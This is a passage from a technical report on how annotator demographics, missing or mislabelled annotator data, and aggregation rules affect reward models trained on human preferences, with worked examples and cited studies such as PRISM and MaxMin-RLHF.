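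Conversely, two groups that dislike offensive answers equally will choose differently if they disagree about what is offensive. A model that gives each answer the same offensiveness score for everybody would record this as a difference in θ(z).

Ratings also reflect differences in how people use a scale. In the data that Occhipinti and colleagues analysed, Black annotators gave above-average ratings for offensiveness (by 0.052), politeness (by 0.028) and intimacy (by 0.048). It would be odd for the same group to find texts both ruder and more polite than other people do, although the texts came from different sources. A tendency to give higher ratings could explain the pattern, and it would cancel out when the same person compares two answers.

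Of the label datasets, the safety data are the closest to AI feedback, because they contain people's judgements of chatbot conversations. Demographics also seem to matter least in these data. The 1.7% maximum that Wang and colleagues report comes from them, and Xu and colleagues also found their weakest demographic signal there.

The subject of a text probably matters as much as the type of judgement. Orlikowski and colleagues cite evidence that annotator characteristics matter most when a text concerns the annotator's own group, as when LGBTQ annotators judge homophobic comments. By analogy, religion might strongly affect which answer people prefer to a question about God but have no effect on which recipe they prefer. A logit that averaged over all prompts would dilute such an effect, which is another reason to let the weights vary by topic.

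### Stated values

Age and education are at best indirect signs of what someone wants from an AI system. Developers can also ask annotators directly what they want and include the answers in z. Occhipinti and colleagues cite research in which annotators' values predicted their judgements better than demographics did, and Orlikowski and colleagues cite a study of sexism labels in which attitudes to the subject mattered more than demographics. But in a simple regression by Xu and colleagues, age and gender had larger coefficients than the annotator's trust in doctors for ratings of doctors' communication.

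PRISM is the best dataset for testing this with AI answers. Before their conversations, participants rated how important it was for an AI system to be, for example, factual, safe or creative. Kirk and colleagues found only weak correlations between these ratings and the reasons participants later gave for choosing an answer. Participants also mostly agreed on some priorities, such as factuality, which they rated 89 out of 100 on average. They disagreed much more about whether answers should reflect their own values, with an average rating of 54 and a standard deviation of 26.

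Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used 29,347 of PRISM's ratings to test whether stated priorities change the weights people put on features of an answer. Their model is a close relative of the structural logit. It predicts ratings instead of choices, and participant i's weight on feature k is

βₖ + γₖ·Sᵢₖ,

where Sᵢₖ is how important the participant said the matching quality was, relative to the other six. If stated priorities are a good guide, γₖ should be positive.

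The result depended on how Chen and colleagues measured the qualities. When they first used a single text feature for each quality, such as the number of cautionary phrases for safety, the average γ was only 0.08 rating points and not significantly different from zero. It rose to 0.42 when they used combinations of 12 text features, chosen to match what participants said they perceived, and to 0.93 when they used other participants' perceptions of the language model that wrote the answer. People who gave priority to a quality preferred models that others saw as strong on it. When the team deliberately matched each priority with the wrong quality, the average fell to −0.06.

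The comparison of measures was not in the original analysis plan, and the last measure describes a whole language model, not a single answer. Still, the comparison suggests that when a structural logit uses automatically scored features, stated values may appear irrelevant because the features miss what people mean by "safe" or "factual".

Participants' specific requests predicted how much they valued length better than their general priorities did. On average, participants rated answers 5.6 points higher for each additional standard deviation of length. This increase was 0.8 points smaller for each standard deviation in how often they had asked for shorter answers in other conversations. Their priorities among the seven qualities did not predict the size of the increase. The true link with requests may be stronger, because the software that searched participants' comments found only about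 a fifth of the requests for shorter or longer answers.

None of this improved predictions about individuals much. The language model that wrote an answer, the answer's position on the screen and the 12 text features together explained about 26% of the variation in ratings within a conversation. The rest could come from personal taste, noise or unmeasured qualities. Yet the most useful personal information Chen and colleagues tried raised the share of correctly ordered pairs by just 0.13 percentage points, while a better pooled model raised it by 1.11. In a later experiment, Kirk and colleagues tuned language models to individual participants and also gained little.

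Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much participants valued several features, especially length, so the small gain doesn't mean that everyone has the same taste. A typical participant had only six conversations, too few to estimate personal weights well. If developers can add only a few questions to an annotator survey, a concrete one such as "Do you prefer shorter answers?" may be more useful than another question about background or general values.

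## What happens when annotator characteristics are missing or unreliable?

A survey question improves θ(z) only if developers ask it, annotators answer it truthfully, and developers interpret the answers correctly. Each of these conditions can fail, and each failure distorts the estimates differently.

### Questions nobody asked

Most reward-model data contain no facts about annotators, which reduces the structural logit to a pooled model.

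Leaving an important question out of a survey makes the results harder to interpret, because the effect of the missing characteristic is attributed to recorded ones that correlate with it. Suppose graduates have a weight of −1 on caution, everyone else has a weight of 1, and age makes no difference. The survey recorded age but not education, and 60% of younger annotators have degrees, compared with 20% of older ones. When two answers differ by one unit of caution, younger annotators pick the more cautious one 45% of the time and older annotators 64%. The fitted weights are therefore −0.19 for younger annotators and 0.57 for older ones. This gap correctly describes these annotators, but it would disappear in a population where young and old had degrees at the same rate.

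Developers who can't survey every annotator can survey some of them and use the answers to estimate the characteristics of the rest. *Modelling trip generation using mobile phone data* (Bwambale, Choudhury and Hess, 2019) does this with phone records, which show users' movements but not their demographics. It treats the demographics as a hidden variable and calibrates the model on a subsample of users for whom they were known. The model's fit and predictions came close to those of a conventional model with observed demographics. A developer could similarly survey 500 of 5,000 annotators and learn how age and education relate to something recorded for all 5,000, such as the topics they ask about, but only if the 500 resemble the rest.

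### Questions some annotators skip

In PRISM, 5.7% of participants preferred not to state their ethnicity. In the English-language part of Community Alignment, 5.3% of annotators declined, according to the tables of Verhoeven and colleagues, but all who declined lived in the United States, where they made up 12% of annotators. People also often decline to state their income, and *Missing data in microrandomized trials* cites evidence that those with very high or very low incomes may do so most often.

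Statisticians classify missing answers by their cause. *Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* (Hughes, Heron and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definitions. Answers about politics are missing completely at random if a software fault skipped the question for a random set of annotators. They are missing at random if younger annotators skip the question more often but, among people of the same age, skipping is unrelated to politics. They are missing not at random if conservatives skip it more often than liberals who match them on everything recorded. Developers cannot distinguish the last two cases using the recorded data, so they have to judge from what they know about the survey.

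The simplest response is to drop everyone with a missing answer. *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Exposure Odds Ratios in Complete Records Logistic Regression* (Bartlett, Harel and Carpenter, 2015) shows that this leaves the estimates of a logistic regression unbiased under a wide range of conditions. If conservatives skip a question more often, but those who skip it have the same tastes as those who answer, the conservatives who remain still give the right θ(z) for conservatives. An average over all annotators would need reweighting, because conservatives would be underrepresented. Dropping people can also discard a lot of data. If each annotator has a 5% chance of skipping each of ten questions, independently, about 40% of annotators will have at least one missing answer.

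Logistic regression can avoid bias in some cases where missingness depends on the outcome. But *Complete case logistic regression with a dichotomised continuous outcome* finds bias when the yes-or-no outcome comes from an underlying continuous quantity and missingness depends on that quantity. A choice in a random-utility model is this kind of outcome, since A is chosen over B when its utility is higher. The bias was very small when missingness depended only weakly on the continuous quantity, and it grew as that dependence strengthened and as more data were missing.

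#### Keeping the people who skipped

Developers can treat "not stated" as its own category, so that θ(z) gives these annotators separate weights. *Contrasting imputation with a latent variable approach to dealing with missing income* (Sanko, Hess and colleagues, 2014) did this for 368 commuters who each made ten choices between rail or bus options. The 12.5% who hadn't reported their income were about as sensitive to fares as those who reported an average income.

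This keeps everyone's choices but doesn't reveal which group the annotators who didn't answer belong to. It can also distort the effects of other characteristics. *Imputation of missing covariate in randomized controlled trials with a continuous outcome* explains that the resulting estimate is a weighted average of an effect adjusted for the incomplete characteristic and one that isn't. For example, among annotators who withheld their education, an apparent effect of age may be an effect of education.

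Multiple imputation fills each gap with a random draw from the values that seem plausible given everything else about the person. The analyst creates several completed datasets, fits the model to each and averages the results. Brownstone (1997), in *Multiple Imputation Methodology for Missing Data, Non-Random Response, and Panel Attrition*, gives the variance of that average as

U + (1 + 1/m)·B,

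where m is the number of datasets, U the average variance within a dataset and B the variance of the estimates between datasets. With m = 5, U = 0.010 and B = 0.004, the standard error is 0.12, compared with 0.10 if the analyst treated the filled-in values as facts.

Missing characteristics have to be imputed using the annotator's choices, which is awkward in a structural logit because the labels A and B are arbitrary and don't help predict, for example, her education. The imputation model has to combine each choice with the feature difference between the two answers, so that it can use whether she picked the more cautious one. Suppose two equally large groups have weights of 2 and −2 on caution, and 30% of annotators withheld their group. If software assigns those people at random, half of them are put in the wrong group, and the estimated weights shrink to about 1.19 and −1.19.

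*Multiple imputation of covariates by fully conditional specification* (Bartlett, Seaman and colleagues, 2012) addresses this clash between standard imputation and models with interactions. The method proposes a value for each missing answer and accepts it more often if it fits the main model. In the example, it would put a person whose only choice was the cautious answer in the first group in 88% of draws. The method requires answers to be missing at random and the imputation models to be correct.

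The fourth approach estimates the missing characteristic and the preferences together. If wᵢ stands for the facts about annotator i that the developer does have, the likelihood is

Lᵢ = Σ_z P(z | wᵢ) · P(recorded answer | z) · ∏ⱼ P(choice j | θ(z)).

The middle factor is 1 for anyone who gave no answer. Sanko and colleagues use a version with a continuous hidden income, so the choices of people who withheld their income also help to estimate it. On their data, this version gave similar results to imputation, possibly because people who withheld their incomes earned about as much as the others.

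#### When silent annotators also prefer differently

All four approaches can fail if annotators who withhold a characteristic have different tastes from those in the same group who report it. Suppose 200 of 400 annotators are religious. Of these, 100 have a weight of 2 on caution, and all of them report their religion. The other 100 have a weight of 0, and 50 of them don't report their religion. The 200 non-religious annotators also have a weight of 0, and all report that they are not religious. Each annotator makes one comparison between answers that differ by one unit of caution. The table gives the weights an analyst would estimate if there were no sampling noise.

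| Method | Religious | Non-religious | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete records | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.80 |
| Dropping the silent annotators | 1.12 | 0.00 | 1.12 |
| "Not stated" as a category | 1.12 | 0.00 | 1.12 |
| Multiple imputation | 1.06 | −0.06 | 1.12 |
| Joint likelihood | 1.06 | −0.06 | 1.12 |

The gap is 40% too large whichever method the developer uses. Imputation and the joint likelihood estimate how religion relates to choices from the people who answered both questions, then apply that relationship to the 50 who didn't. *Multiple imputation with missing indicators as proxies for unmeasured variables* combined imputation with a "not stated" indicator in simulations. This generally reduced the bias when answers were missing not at random, but sometimes increased it if an unmeasured factor also affected the outcome.

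A developer can calculate the worst cases without knowing why people kept silent. If every silent annotator who picked the cautious answer was religious and the others weren't, the gap is 1.54. In the opposite case it is 0.38. The gap is positive in both cases, so religious annotators in this sample like caution more, whatever the silent ones believe. Such bounds are often wide. Brownstone cites a survey in which 78% of respondents had jobs and 18.4% of the sample hadn't responded, so the overall employment rate could be anywhere from 63% to 82%. A larger survey with the same response rate wouldn't narrow that range. He recommends spending more on reducing non-response and interviewing a sample of the people who didn't answer. In the example, such interviews would show that the silent annotators were all religious, and adding them back would restore the weight of 0.80.

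### Labels that are wrong

Take the two equally large groups with weights of 2 and −2 again, and suppose the records put a random 20% of each group in the other one. The first group really picks the cautious answer 88.1% of the time and the second 11.9%. Among annotators with the first label, the rate is

0.8 × 0.881 + 0.2 × 0.119 ≈ 0.73,

which corresponds to a weight of log(0.728/0.272) ≈ 0.99. A fifth of the labels are wrong, and the estimate is half the true weight. If half the labels are wrong, both labels describe the same mixture of people, and the difference vanishes.

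A known error rate e is enough to undo this. If p₁ and p₂ are the observed rates for the two labels, the first group's true rate is

((1 − e)·p₁ − e·p₂) / (1 − 2e) = (0.8 × 0.728 − 0.2 × 0.272) / 0.6 ≈ 0.881,

and the weight is 2 again. But the result depends heavily on the assumed error rate.

| Assumed error rate | Corrected rate | Corrected weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73% | 0.99 |
| 10% | 79% | 1.30 |
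| 15% | 83% | 1.56 |
| 20% (correct) | 88% | 2.00 |
| 25% | 96% | 3.10 |
| 30% | 107% | Impossible |

Overestimating the error rate by five percentage points does more harm than underestimating it by five. The impossible value in the last row shows that the true rate is below about 27%. When nobody knows the rate, *Exposure misclassification bias in the estimation of vaccine effectiveness* suggests trying a range of plausible values.

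The correction also increases sampling error. With 500 annotators per label and one comparison each, the standard error of the weight is 0.14 with perfect labels and 0.26 after the correction, so the developer would need about 3.6 times as many annotators for the same precision. *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies* points out that this kind of correction doesn't recover anyone's true value. The developer learns what the two groups prefer but not which annotators are mislabeled.

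#### Small groups and more than two groups

Labelling errors bias the estimates for small groups more. If the second group makes up only 10% of annotators and the labels are still wrong for 20% of each group, 69% of the people labelled as the minority belong to the majority. The minority's estimated weight is then 0.60, which suggests that its members like caution, although the true weight is −2. The majority's estimate is 1.82, close to correct. *Bias due to differential and non-differential disease- and exposure misclassification* gives equations for groups of unequal size, with a separate error rate for each. Here they recover the true weight of −2 if the developer knows both error rates.

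In both examples, the gap between the groups shrinks but keeps its direction. *Challenges and pitfalls in analyzing, reporting, and interpreting health effects* notes exceptions, one of which arises with more than two categories. Suppose people with low, medium and high education have weights of 0, 0 and 2, and the records swap 20% of the medium and high groups. The medium group then appears to have a weight of 0.31, although people with medium education have the same taste as people with low education.

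Errors can also depend on preferences. Ferrari, Freedman and colleagues, in *Information bias*, call errors differential if they vary with the outcome. Differential errors can create an apparent difference between groups that don't differ. Suppose graduates and non-graduates are equally numerous, and in each group half the annotators have a weight of 2 on caution and half have −2. If a fifth of the non-graduates who like caution falsely claim a degree, the estimated weights are 0.14 for people recorded as graduates and −0.17 for the others. Applying the formula for random errors would enlarge this false gap.

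#### Finding the error rate

Researchers usually estimate error rates from repeated measurements or official records, according to the literature review in *Partial Identification of Binary Choice Models with Misreported Outcomes* (2024). If a data company and a developer each ask annotators about their education, and each answer has an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the two records will disagree for 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 32% of people. The developer can work backwards from that 32% to the 20% error rate. This method underestimates the error rate if mistakes repeat, because someone who tells the same lie twice goes unnoticed.

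Kasahara and Shimotsu (2019), in *Identification of Regression Models with a Misclassified and Endogenous Binary Regressor*, prove that an ordinary covariate can also replace the known rate if it is related to the true category but not to the recording errors. Their model also needs an instrument, because it allows hidden factors to affect both the category and the outcome. For education, the covariate might be occupation, but this would not work if people who falsely report a degree also report a false job to match.

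Once developers have an error rate, they can correct a whole structural logit through the joint likelihood above. The factor P(recorded answer | z) becomes the probability of the recorded label given the true category, as *Validation Study Methods for Estimating Odds Ratio* describes for logistic regression. If each annotator makes many comparisons, the likelihood should also include personal deviations from θ(z). Without them, the model may classify a graduate who dislikes caution as a mislabelled non-graduate, even if her label is correct and her preferences are just unusual for a graduate.

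*A general method for dealing with misclassification in regression* (Kuechenhoff, Mwalili and Lesaffre, 2006) describes a method that suits neural networks because it treats the fitted model as a black box. The analyst adds more labelling errors, observes how the estimates change, and extrapolates back to no errors. In the example, applying the 20% swap a second time lowers the estimate from 0.99 to 0.56, and a third time to 0.33. A quadratic curve through these three points gives 1.60 at zero error. That is much closer to 2, but the remaining error shows how much the result depends on the choice of curve. *Asymptotic Variance Estimation for the Misclassification SIMEX* (Küchenhoff, Lederer and Lesaffre, 2006) derives standard errors for the method.

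Numerical characteristics have the same problem. Suppose annotators rate how much they value caution from 0 to 100, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 26. If the random error in them has a standard deviation of 13, the true scores account for 75% of the variance. In a linear regression, the estimated effect of the rating would then be 75% of the true effect. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* reports that in logistic regression this factor holds only approximately, and only when errors are small or effects are modest.

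Some signs of disagreement can be detected even when the recorded annotator characteristics are useless. *Assumption-Lean Differential Variance Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effect Detection* (2025) simulated a randomised trial in which a treatment's effect depended on a personal characteristic, and measured that characteristic with increasing error. Once the measurement was pure noise, tests that relied on it failed, but tests that compared the spread of outcomes still reliably detected that the effect varied. To use yes-or-no choices this way, a developer would need several from each annotator, as with the hidden disagreement described earlier.

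### Education or recruitment wave?

A characteristic can be accurate for every annotator and still be misleading. In their July 2026 study of what reward models memorise, Verhoeven and colleagues trained the same small model on 25 different selections of annotators and compared how well it predicted a person's choices when those choices were in the training data and when they weren't. In Community Alignment, the drop was especially large for annotators with at most secondary education. Nearly all of them joined in the second recruitment wave, so the larger drop may reflect the wave rather than their education.

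These annotators differed from the rest most clearly in when they joined. They made up 14% of all annotators but almost all of the second wave. They didn't differ in English proficiency or in the topics they discussed, which counts against schooling, the most obvious explanation. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore treat the result as an artefact of how the dataset was collected.

Even a structural logit couldn't rule out an effect of education. Of about 770 annotators, roughly 15 with little schooling joined in the first wave and about 8 with more schooling joined in the second. Only these people's choices can separate the effect of education from that of wave. Under the earlier assumptions about how much annotators vary, the less educated group's weight on caution would have to differ between waves by almost 0.6 for the difference to reach twice its standard error. Recording the wave and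 including it in z would make this uncertainty visible, but only recruiting people of every education level in every wave would remove it. The two groups might also differ in how consistently they choose, which would make the less consistent group's choices harder to predict.

The reward model had no data on annotators' education or wave, so it must have learned the pattern from prompts and choices. A model can therefore reflect annotator characteristics even when the developer leaves them out of the data.

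### Guesses, countries and hidden types

A developer without records could ask a language model to guess each annotator's age from their writing and choices. Random mistakes would shrink the estimated differences between groups, as before. Guesses that follow preferences are a greater danger. Suppose age is unrelated to caution, and half of all annotators have a weight of 2 on caution and half a weight of −2. If the language model guesses "older" for 60% of the people who like caution and 40% of those who don't, the structural logit estimates a gap of 0.61 between the age groups, which comes entirely from the language model's stereotype.

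Occhipinti and colleagues tested a different task, in which language models judged texts as members of a group, but their results are a reason for caution. Asian annotators rated emails as slightly less polite than average, by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1, but giving instruction-tuned models an Asian profile raised their ratings by 0.029. A developer who wants to use guessed characteristics should at least base the guesses on information other than the choices, and check them against a subsample of annotators who stated their age.

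An annotator's country is easier to collect than personal characteristics, but it is a poor substitute for them. In the English-language part of Community Alignment, the most common ethnicity in an annotator's country matches the annotator's stated ethnicity in only 63% of cases. The errors are also systematic, because inferring ethnicity this way would label every Black, Hispanic and Asian American as white. No correction could recover separate weights for these groups without further data. Country is more useful as a characteristic in its own right, although it may still reflect language or local recruitment.

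Hidden types inferred from choices avoid both problems. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes to learn several shared reward functions from many annotators' comparisons and to describe each annotator as a blend of them. It uses no demographics, so there are no demographic records to get wrong. But the weights in each annotator's blend must add up to one, and the scale is the same for everyone, so the model may wrongly represent careless clicking as a mixture of opposed tastes. Hidden types can also show, for example, that a third of annotators dislike caution, but not whether those people are mostly old, religious or poor, and they give no prediction for a new user who hasn't yet compared any answers.

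### Privacy

Developers have good reasons not to ask annotators about their religion, politics or ethnicity. These characteristics may help to explain contested choices, but people may not want an employer or a technology company to store them. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation includes all three in its special categories of data and prohibits organisations from processing them unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

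Removing names gives annotators' privacy limited protection. Six age bands, two genders, five levels of education, six ethnic groups and five political positions make 1,800 combinations, while Community Alignment has fewer than 1,000 annotators per country on average. Many annotators would be the only person with their combination, and their prompts and choices would be attached to it. Broader categories reduce this risk but hide differences within each category.

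Fear of exposure also makes the data worse. Hughes and colleagues give the example of teenagers who skip questions about cannabis because they worry that parents or teachers will find out. Their answers are missing not at random, the case standard methods handle worst. A credible promise of confidentiality could therefore improve the estimates as well as protect annotators.

Randomised response, an old survey technique, deliberately introduces misclassification to protect annotators' privacy. Each annotator privately rolls a ten-sided die and gives the opposite of the true answer on a one or a two. A single answer then reveals little about the annotator, but the developer knows that 20% of answers are false and can correct for this exactly. In the example with weights of 2 and −2, the technique requires 3.6 times as many annotators, and it works only if they follow the instructions.

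Another option is to leave the sensitive records with the company that recruited the annotators. Brownstone describes how the builder of a public dataset can use confidential information, such as exact addresses, to produce five to ten imputed versions of a missing variable and release only those. The company could do the same for developers, although its imputation model would have to include the annotators' choices.

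The table sets out the main cases, with the remedies that fit each one.

| Case | Effect on the estimates | Remedy | What the remedy assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never collected | Disagreement disappears into the average or shows up under other characteristics | Survey a subsample, or infer hidden types | The subsample resembles the rest; each person makes several varied choices |
| Missing, but silent annotators share their group's tastes | θ(z) stays correct if developers drop them, but precision falls | Multiple imputation or joint likelihood | Answers are missing at random, and the imputation model fits the logit |
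| Missing, and silent annotators prefer differently | All four standard methods can be biased | Follow-up interviews or worst-case bounds | Interviewees are typical of the silent annotators; bounds assume little but may be wide |
| Wrong at random | With two groups, the gap shrinks; small groups can appear to have the opposite taste | Correct with a known error rate | The rate is right, and errors are unrelated to preferences |
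| Wrong in a way that follows preferences | False differences can appear | Check labels against independent records | The records don't share the same errors |
| Right, but standing for something else | A real difference gets the wrong explanation | Record the rival explanation and recruit across both | Enough people separate the two, and no third cause remains |

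## What could developers do with the disagreement once it is measured?

A developer with trustworthy estimates of how groups differ can most easily use them to check an existing reward model. It is harder to use them to build one language model for everybody, because the developer has to decide whose preferences count, or to give different people different answers, because the developer has to decide how far to follow each person's preferences.

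### Auditing a pooled reward model

A neural reward model has no named weights to compare with a group's, but the developer can approximate it with some. Over the pairs that annotators judged, a linear regression of the model's reward gap on the feature differences,

r(A) − r(B) ≈ η · [φ(A) − φ(B)],

gives one weight for each feature. The pooled reward contradicts a group on a feature if its weight and the group's average weight have opposite signs, and the confidence interval for the group excludes zero. An audit report could then look like the table below. The weights are invented, but the intervals are as wide as 67 comparisons per annotator would make them under the earlier assumptions.

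| Group | Annotators | Feature | Pooled weight | Group's weight (95% interval) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50 | 400 | Caution | −0.20 | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.40) | Contradiction |
| Graduates | 100 | Humour | 0.15 | −0.10 (−0.30 to 0.10) | Unclear |
| Second-language readers | 50 | Length | 0.40 | 0.80 (0.51 to 1.09) | Same direction |

Noisier choices shrink a group's weights but don't reverse them, so the result in the first row would hold even if older annotators clicked carelessly. The last row is harder to interpret because second-language readers may care more about length than other people do, or they may just choose more consistently.

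A simpler check, which needs no features, is to count how often the pooled reward correctly predicts each group's held-out choices. If it is right less than 50% of the time for a group, that group would be better off with the reward reversed. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) trained single reward models on the choices of two groups with opposing preferences, both simulated by GPT-4. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

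| Majority to minority in training | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Overall, equal test groups | Overall, test groups mixed as in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% | 64.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% | 68.5% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% | 68.9% |

A developer who tests on the same mix of people as in training sees almost the same overall accuracy with a 10:1 majority as with a 1:1 split, even though the reward model gets most of the minority's choices wrong at 10:1.

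The audit should also cover the trained language model's answers. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) warns that training against the reward can magnify aggregation errors that looked minor in the reward model. In the earlier joke example, the pooled reward wrongly favours the joke by 0.055. With a penalty of β = 0.1 for moving away from the reference model, training multiplies the odds of the joke by e^(0.055/0.1) ≈ 1.7. With β = 0.01, it multiplies them by about 245.

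A contradiction doesn't oblige the developer to side with the group. The developer might retrain the model if older people want more caution in answers about medicines, but might overrule a group that rewards flattery.

### Groups have no common unit of utility

A developer who releases one language model for everyone has to weigh groups against each other, and so needs to know how strong each group's preference is as well as its direction. The estimated weights don't show which group's preference is stronger, because each group's weights are its tastes multiplied by its own scale. Allison (1999), in *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, and Hoetker warn against comparing groups' logit coefficients directly for this reason.

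Suppose one group has estimated weights of 2 on accuracy and 1.5 on caution, while an equally large group has 1 and −1. Their choices fit two explanations equally well. If both groups choose with the same amount of noise, the average weight on caution is 0.25, and the shared model should be slightly more cautious. If instead both groups care equally about accuracy and the second chooses with twice the noise, its weights on the first group's scale are 2 and −2. The average weight on caution is then −0.25, and the shared model should be less cautious.

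Allison proposes removing the effect of unequal noise by assuming that at least one weight is the same in both groups. For AI answers, even the weight on accuracy may not meet this assumption, because experts may care about accuracy more than other people do.

Asking for ratings instead of choices doesn't solve the problem either. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) points out that on a scale from 0 to 100, one annotator may use only 0 to 10 and another only 90 to 100. In machine translation, showing annotators the same correct and incorrect examples might give them the same endpoints, but it is hard to think of examples that would do this for humour or caution.

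The usual solution is to assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy. This measures each person's preferences in units of noise, so people who choose hesitantly count for less. That may be a reasonable convention, but the data can't show that it is fair.

### Which rule for combining groups?

In their survey, Liu, Shi and Sun leave open whether the goal should be average utility, the utility of a subgroup, personalised utility or some robust combination. Suppose two equally large groups must receive the same answer, chosen from three. Answers A, B and C are worth 10, 5 and 7 to the first group, and 0, 4 and 2 to the second. The table shows which answer each rule selects, and which it selects if we add 10 to all of the second group's utilities or instead triple them.

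| Rule | Original utilities | Second group plus 10 | Second group tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | A | A | B |
| Highest minimum (max-min) | B | A | C |
| Highest product (Nash welfare) | B | A | B |
| Smallest maximum regret | C | C | B |

Regret is how much a group loses compared with its own favourite answer. With C, the first group's regret is 3 and the second group's is 2. With A, the second group's regret is 4, and with B, the first group's is 5.

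Adding 10 doesn't change anyone's choices, and neither does tripling if the noise triples too. A developer therefore can't tell the three columns apart, but no rule gives the same answer in all three. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) classifies rules for combining rewards by the same two tests, which it calls translation and scale independence.

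*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* uses the first test to argue for averaging. Shirali and colleagues consider rules that score an answer using only each group's reward for that answer. They require a rule to produce the same ranking for every set of rewards that fits the choices, and prove that under weak conditions only a weighted sum of the groups' rewards meets this requirement. This excludes max-min and Nash welfare. They choose the plain average over people because any other weights would count people unequally. *The Sign Estimator* also defends averaging, arguing that it follows from widely accepted axioms.

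The theorem assumes that every type of person chooses with the same known noise. Without that assumption the average fails too, as the last column shows. The theorem doesn't cover minimising the largest regret, because a group's regret depends on its favourite answer as well as on the one being scored. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of rule a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

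### Getting to the average

Shirali and colleagues extend the earlier result that anonymous comparisons can't reveal average utility to any continuous model of choice. Information about annotators helps in stages. If the developer knows which two comparisons came from the same person, a model can estimate how much people's utility gaps vary and correct the predicted choices:

P(A preferred to B) ≈ σ(m) + ½·σ″(m)·V

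Here m is the average utility gap and V is its variance across people. In the joke example, m is −0.8 and V is 7.56. A model that ignores V predicts that 31% of people will pick the joke, and the corrected formula predicts 62%. The true figure is 51%, so the correction overshoots, but it can predict that a majority will pick an answer whose average utility gap is negative.

If every type of person judges every pair, the developer can recover the average exactly from the pairs on which they all agree. With independent logit choices and a utility gap Δᵤ for type u,

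P(all pick A) / P(all pick B) = e^(Σᵤ Δᵤ).

For two types with gaps of 1 and −2, both pick A 8.7% of the time and both pick B 23.7% of the time. The logarithm of the ratio of the first percentage to the second is −1, and dividing it by the number of types gives the average gap, −0.5. The method is wasteful because it discards the 68% of cases in which the two types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any method that trains the language model directly with a consistent loss of this kind has to discard disagreements.

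They tested the idea with Llama-3-8B and three simulated types of user: one liked long texts, one short and one medium-length. A reward model trained on anonymous labels agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, compared with 93.9% for one trained on unanimous labels. But they could redraw the simulated choices until all three types agreed, which would be impractical with real annotators.

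Their more practical suggestion is to train a reward model for each type, average the rewards and relabel the data. A structural logit could supply those rewards. The average reward is the average of θ(z), multiplied by the answer's features, and the developer can average over the product's users instead of the annotators. For example, half the annotators but only a fifth of the users might be over 50. If people over 50 put a weight of 0.4 on caution and younger people put 0.1, the average weight is 0.25 for the annotators and 0.16 for the users. Hidden disagreement within a group would still bias the result.

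### Protecting the group that does worst

Averaging can leave a small group badly served. Chakraborty and colleagues instead sort annotators into groups by their choices and fit a reward model to each group. They then repeatedly find the group with the lowest expected reward and train the language model to maximise that group's reward, minus the usual penalty.

In one test with two opposing groups, the resulting model beat the model it started from in 57.5% of comparisons judged for the first group and 60.0% for the second. A model trained on a single reward, with one group outnumbering the other 10 to 1, won 55.1% and 45.1%. The test used only 50 prompts, so each figure has a standard error of about seven percentage points, and GPT-4 both provided the annotations and judged the results.

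Max-min also has a problem with noise. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) derive in *SharedRep-RLHF* that the worst-off group is the one whose ideal language model would spread its probability most evenly over answers. Careless choices shrink a group's estimated weights, which also makes that spread more even, so the method could end up optimising for a group that merely clicks at random. The result also depends on how the developer normalises rewards, since adding a constant to one group's reward can change which group is worst off without changing any group's ideal model.

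Their own method addresses a different weakness, the shortage of data for training a separate reward model for a small group. It learns a set of shared traits from everybody's comparisons and gives each group its own mixture of those traits. The bound on the estimation error then shrinks with the size of the whole dataset instead of the group's share. The table gives the minority's average score on two simulated tasks.

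| Minority's share | Film reviews, max-min | Film reviews, shared traits | Maths, max-min | Maths, shared traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | Not tested | Not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

With the true rewards, the scores would have been 0.808 and 0.415. Sharing information between groups helped most when the minority was tiny, and on the maths task separate reward models did better once the minority reached 15%. A structural logit also shares information between groups, so it may likewise help with small groups but do worse than separate models for larger ones.

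Chidambaram and colleagues minimise the largest regret instead. For each hidden type k with its own best model πₖ, the regret of a shared model π is

Rₖ(π) = (expected reward of πₖ for type k) − (expected reward of π for type k).

Any constant added to a group's rewards cancels when regret is calculated, so a group doesn't get priority just because its rewards are low. It can still get priority if its rewards have a large scale. On simulated survey respondents, the method's largest regret was 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO. On simulated personalities, it was 3.44, compared with 4.14. These regrets are measured for the types the method inferred, and it recovered the true types poorly on the personality data.

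All the rules need an assumption about scale that comparisons can't test. A developer could work out the preferred answers under several rules and assumptions about noise. Where the results agree, the choice of rule doesn't matter, but otherwise somebody has to make a value judgement and should do so openly.

### Adapting answers to each person

Personalisation avoids some of these conflicts by giving people different answers. The best test with real people is PRISM-X, published in May 2026, in which Kirk and colleagues brought back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries two years after they had given their original feedback. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which:

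- a generic model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct
- the same model tuned with DPO on everyone's PRISM choices
- a personalised version, tuned on the same data with ten learned "soft tokens" that represent the individual participant
- a prompted model, which received a description of the participant's demographics, with or without a summary of past preferences

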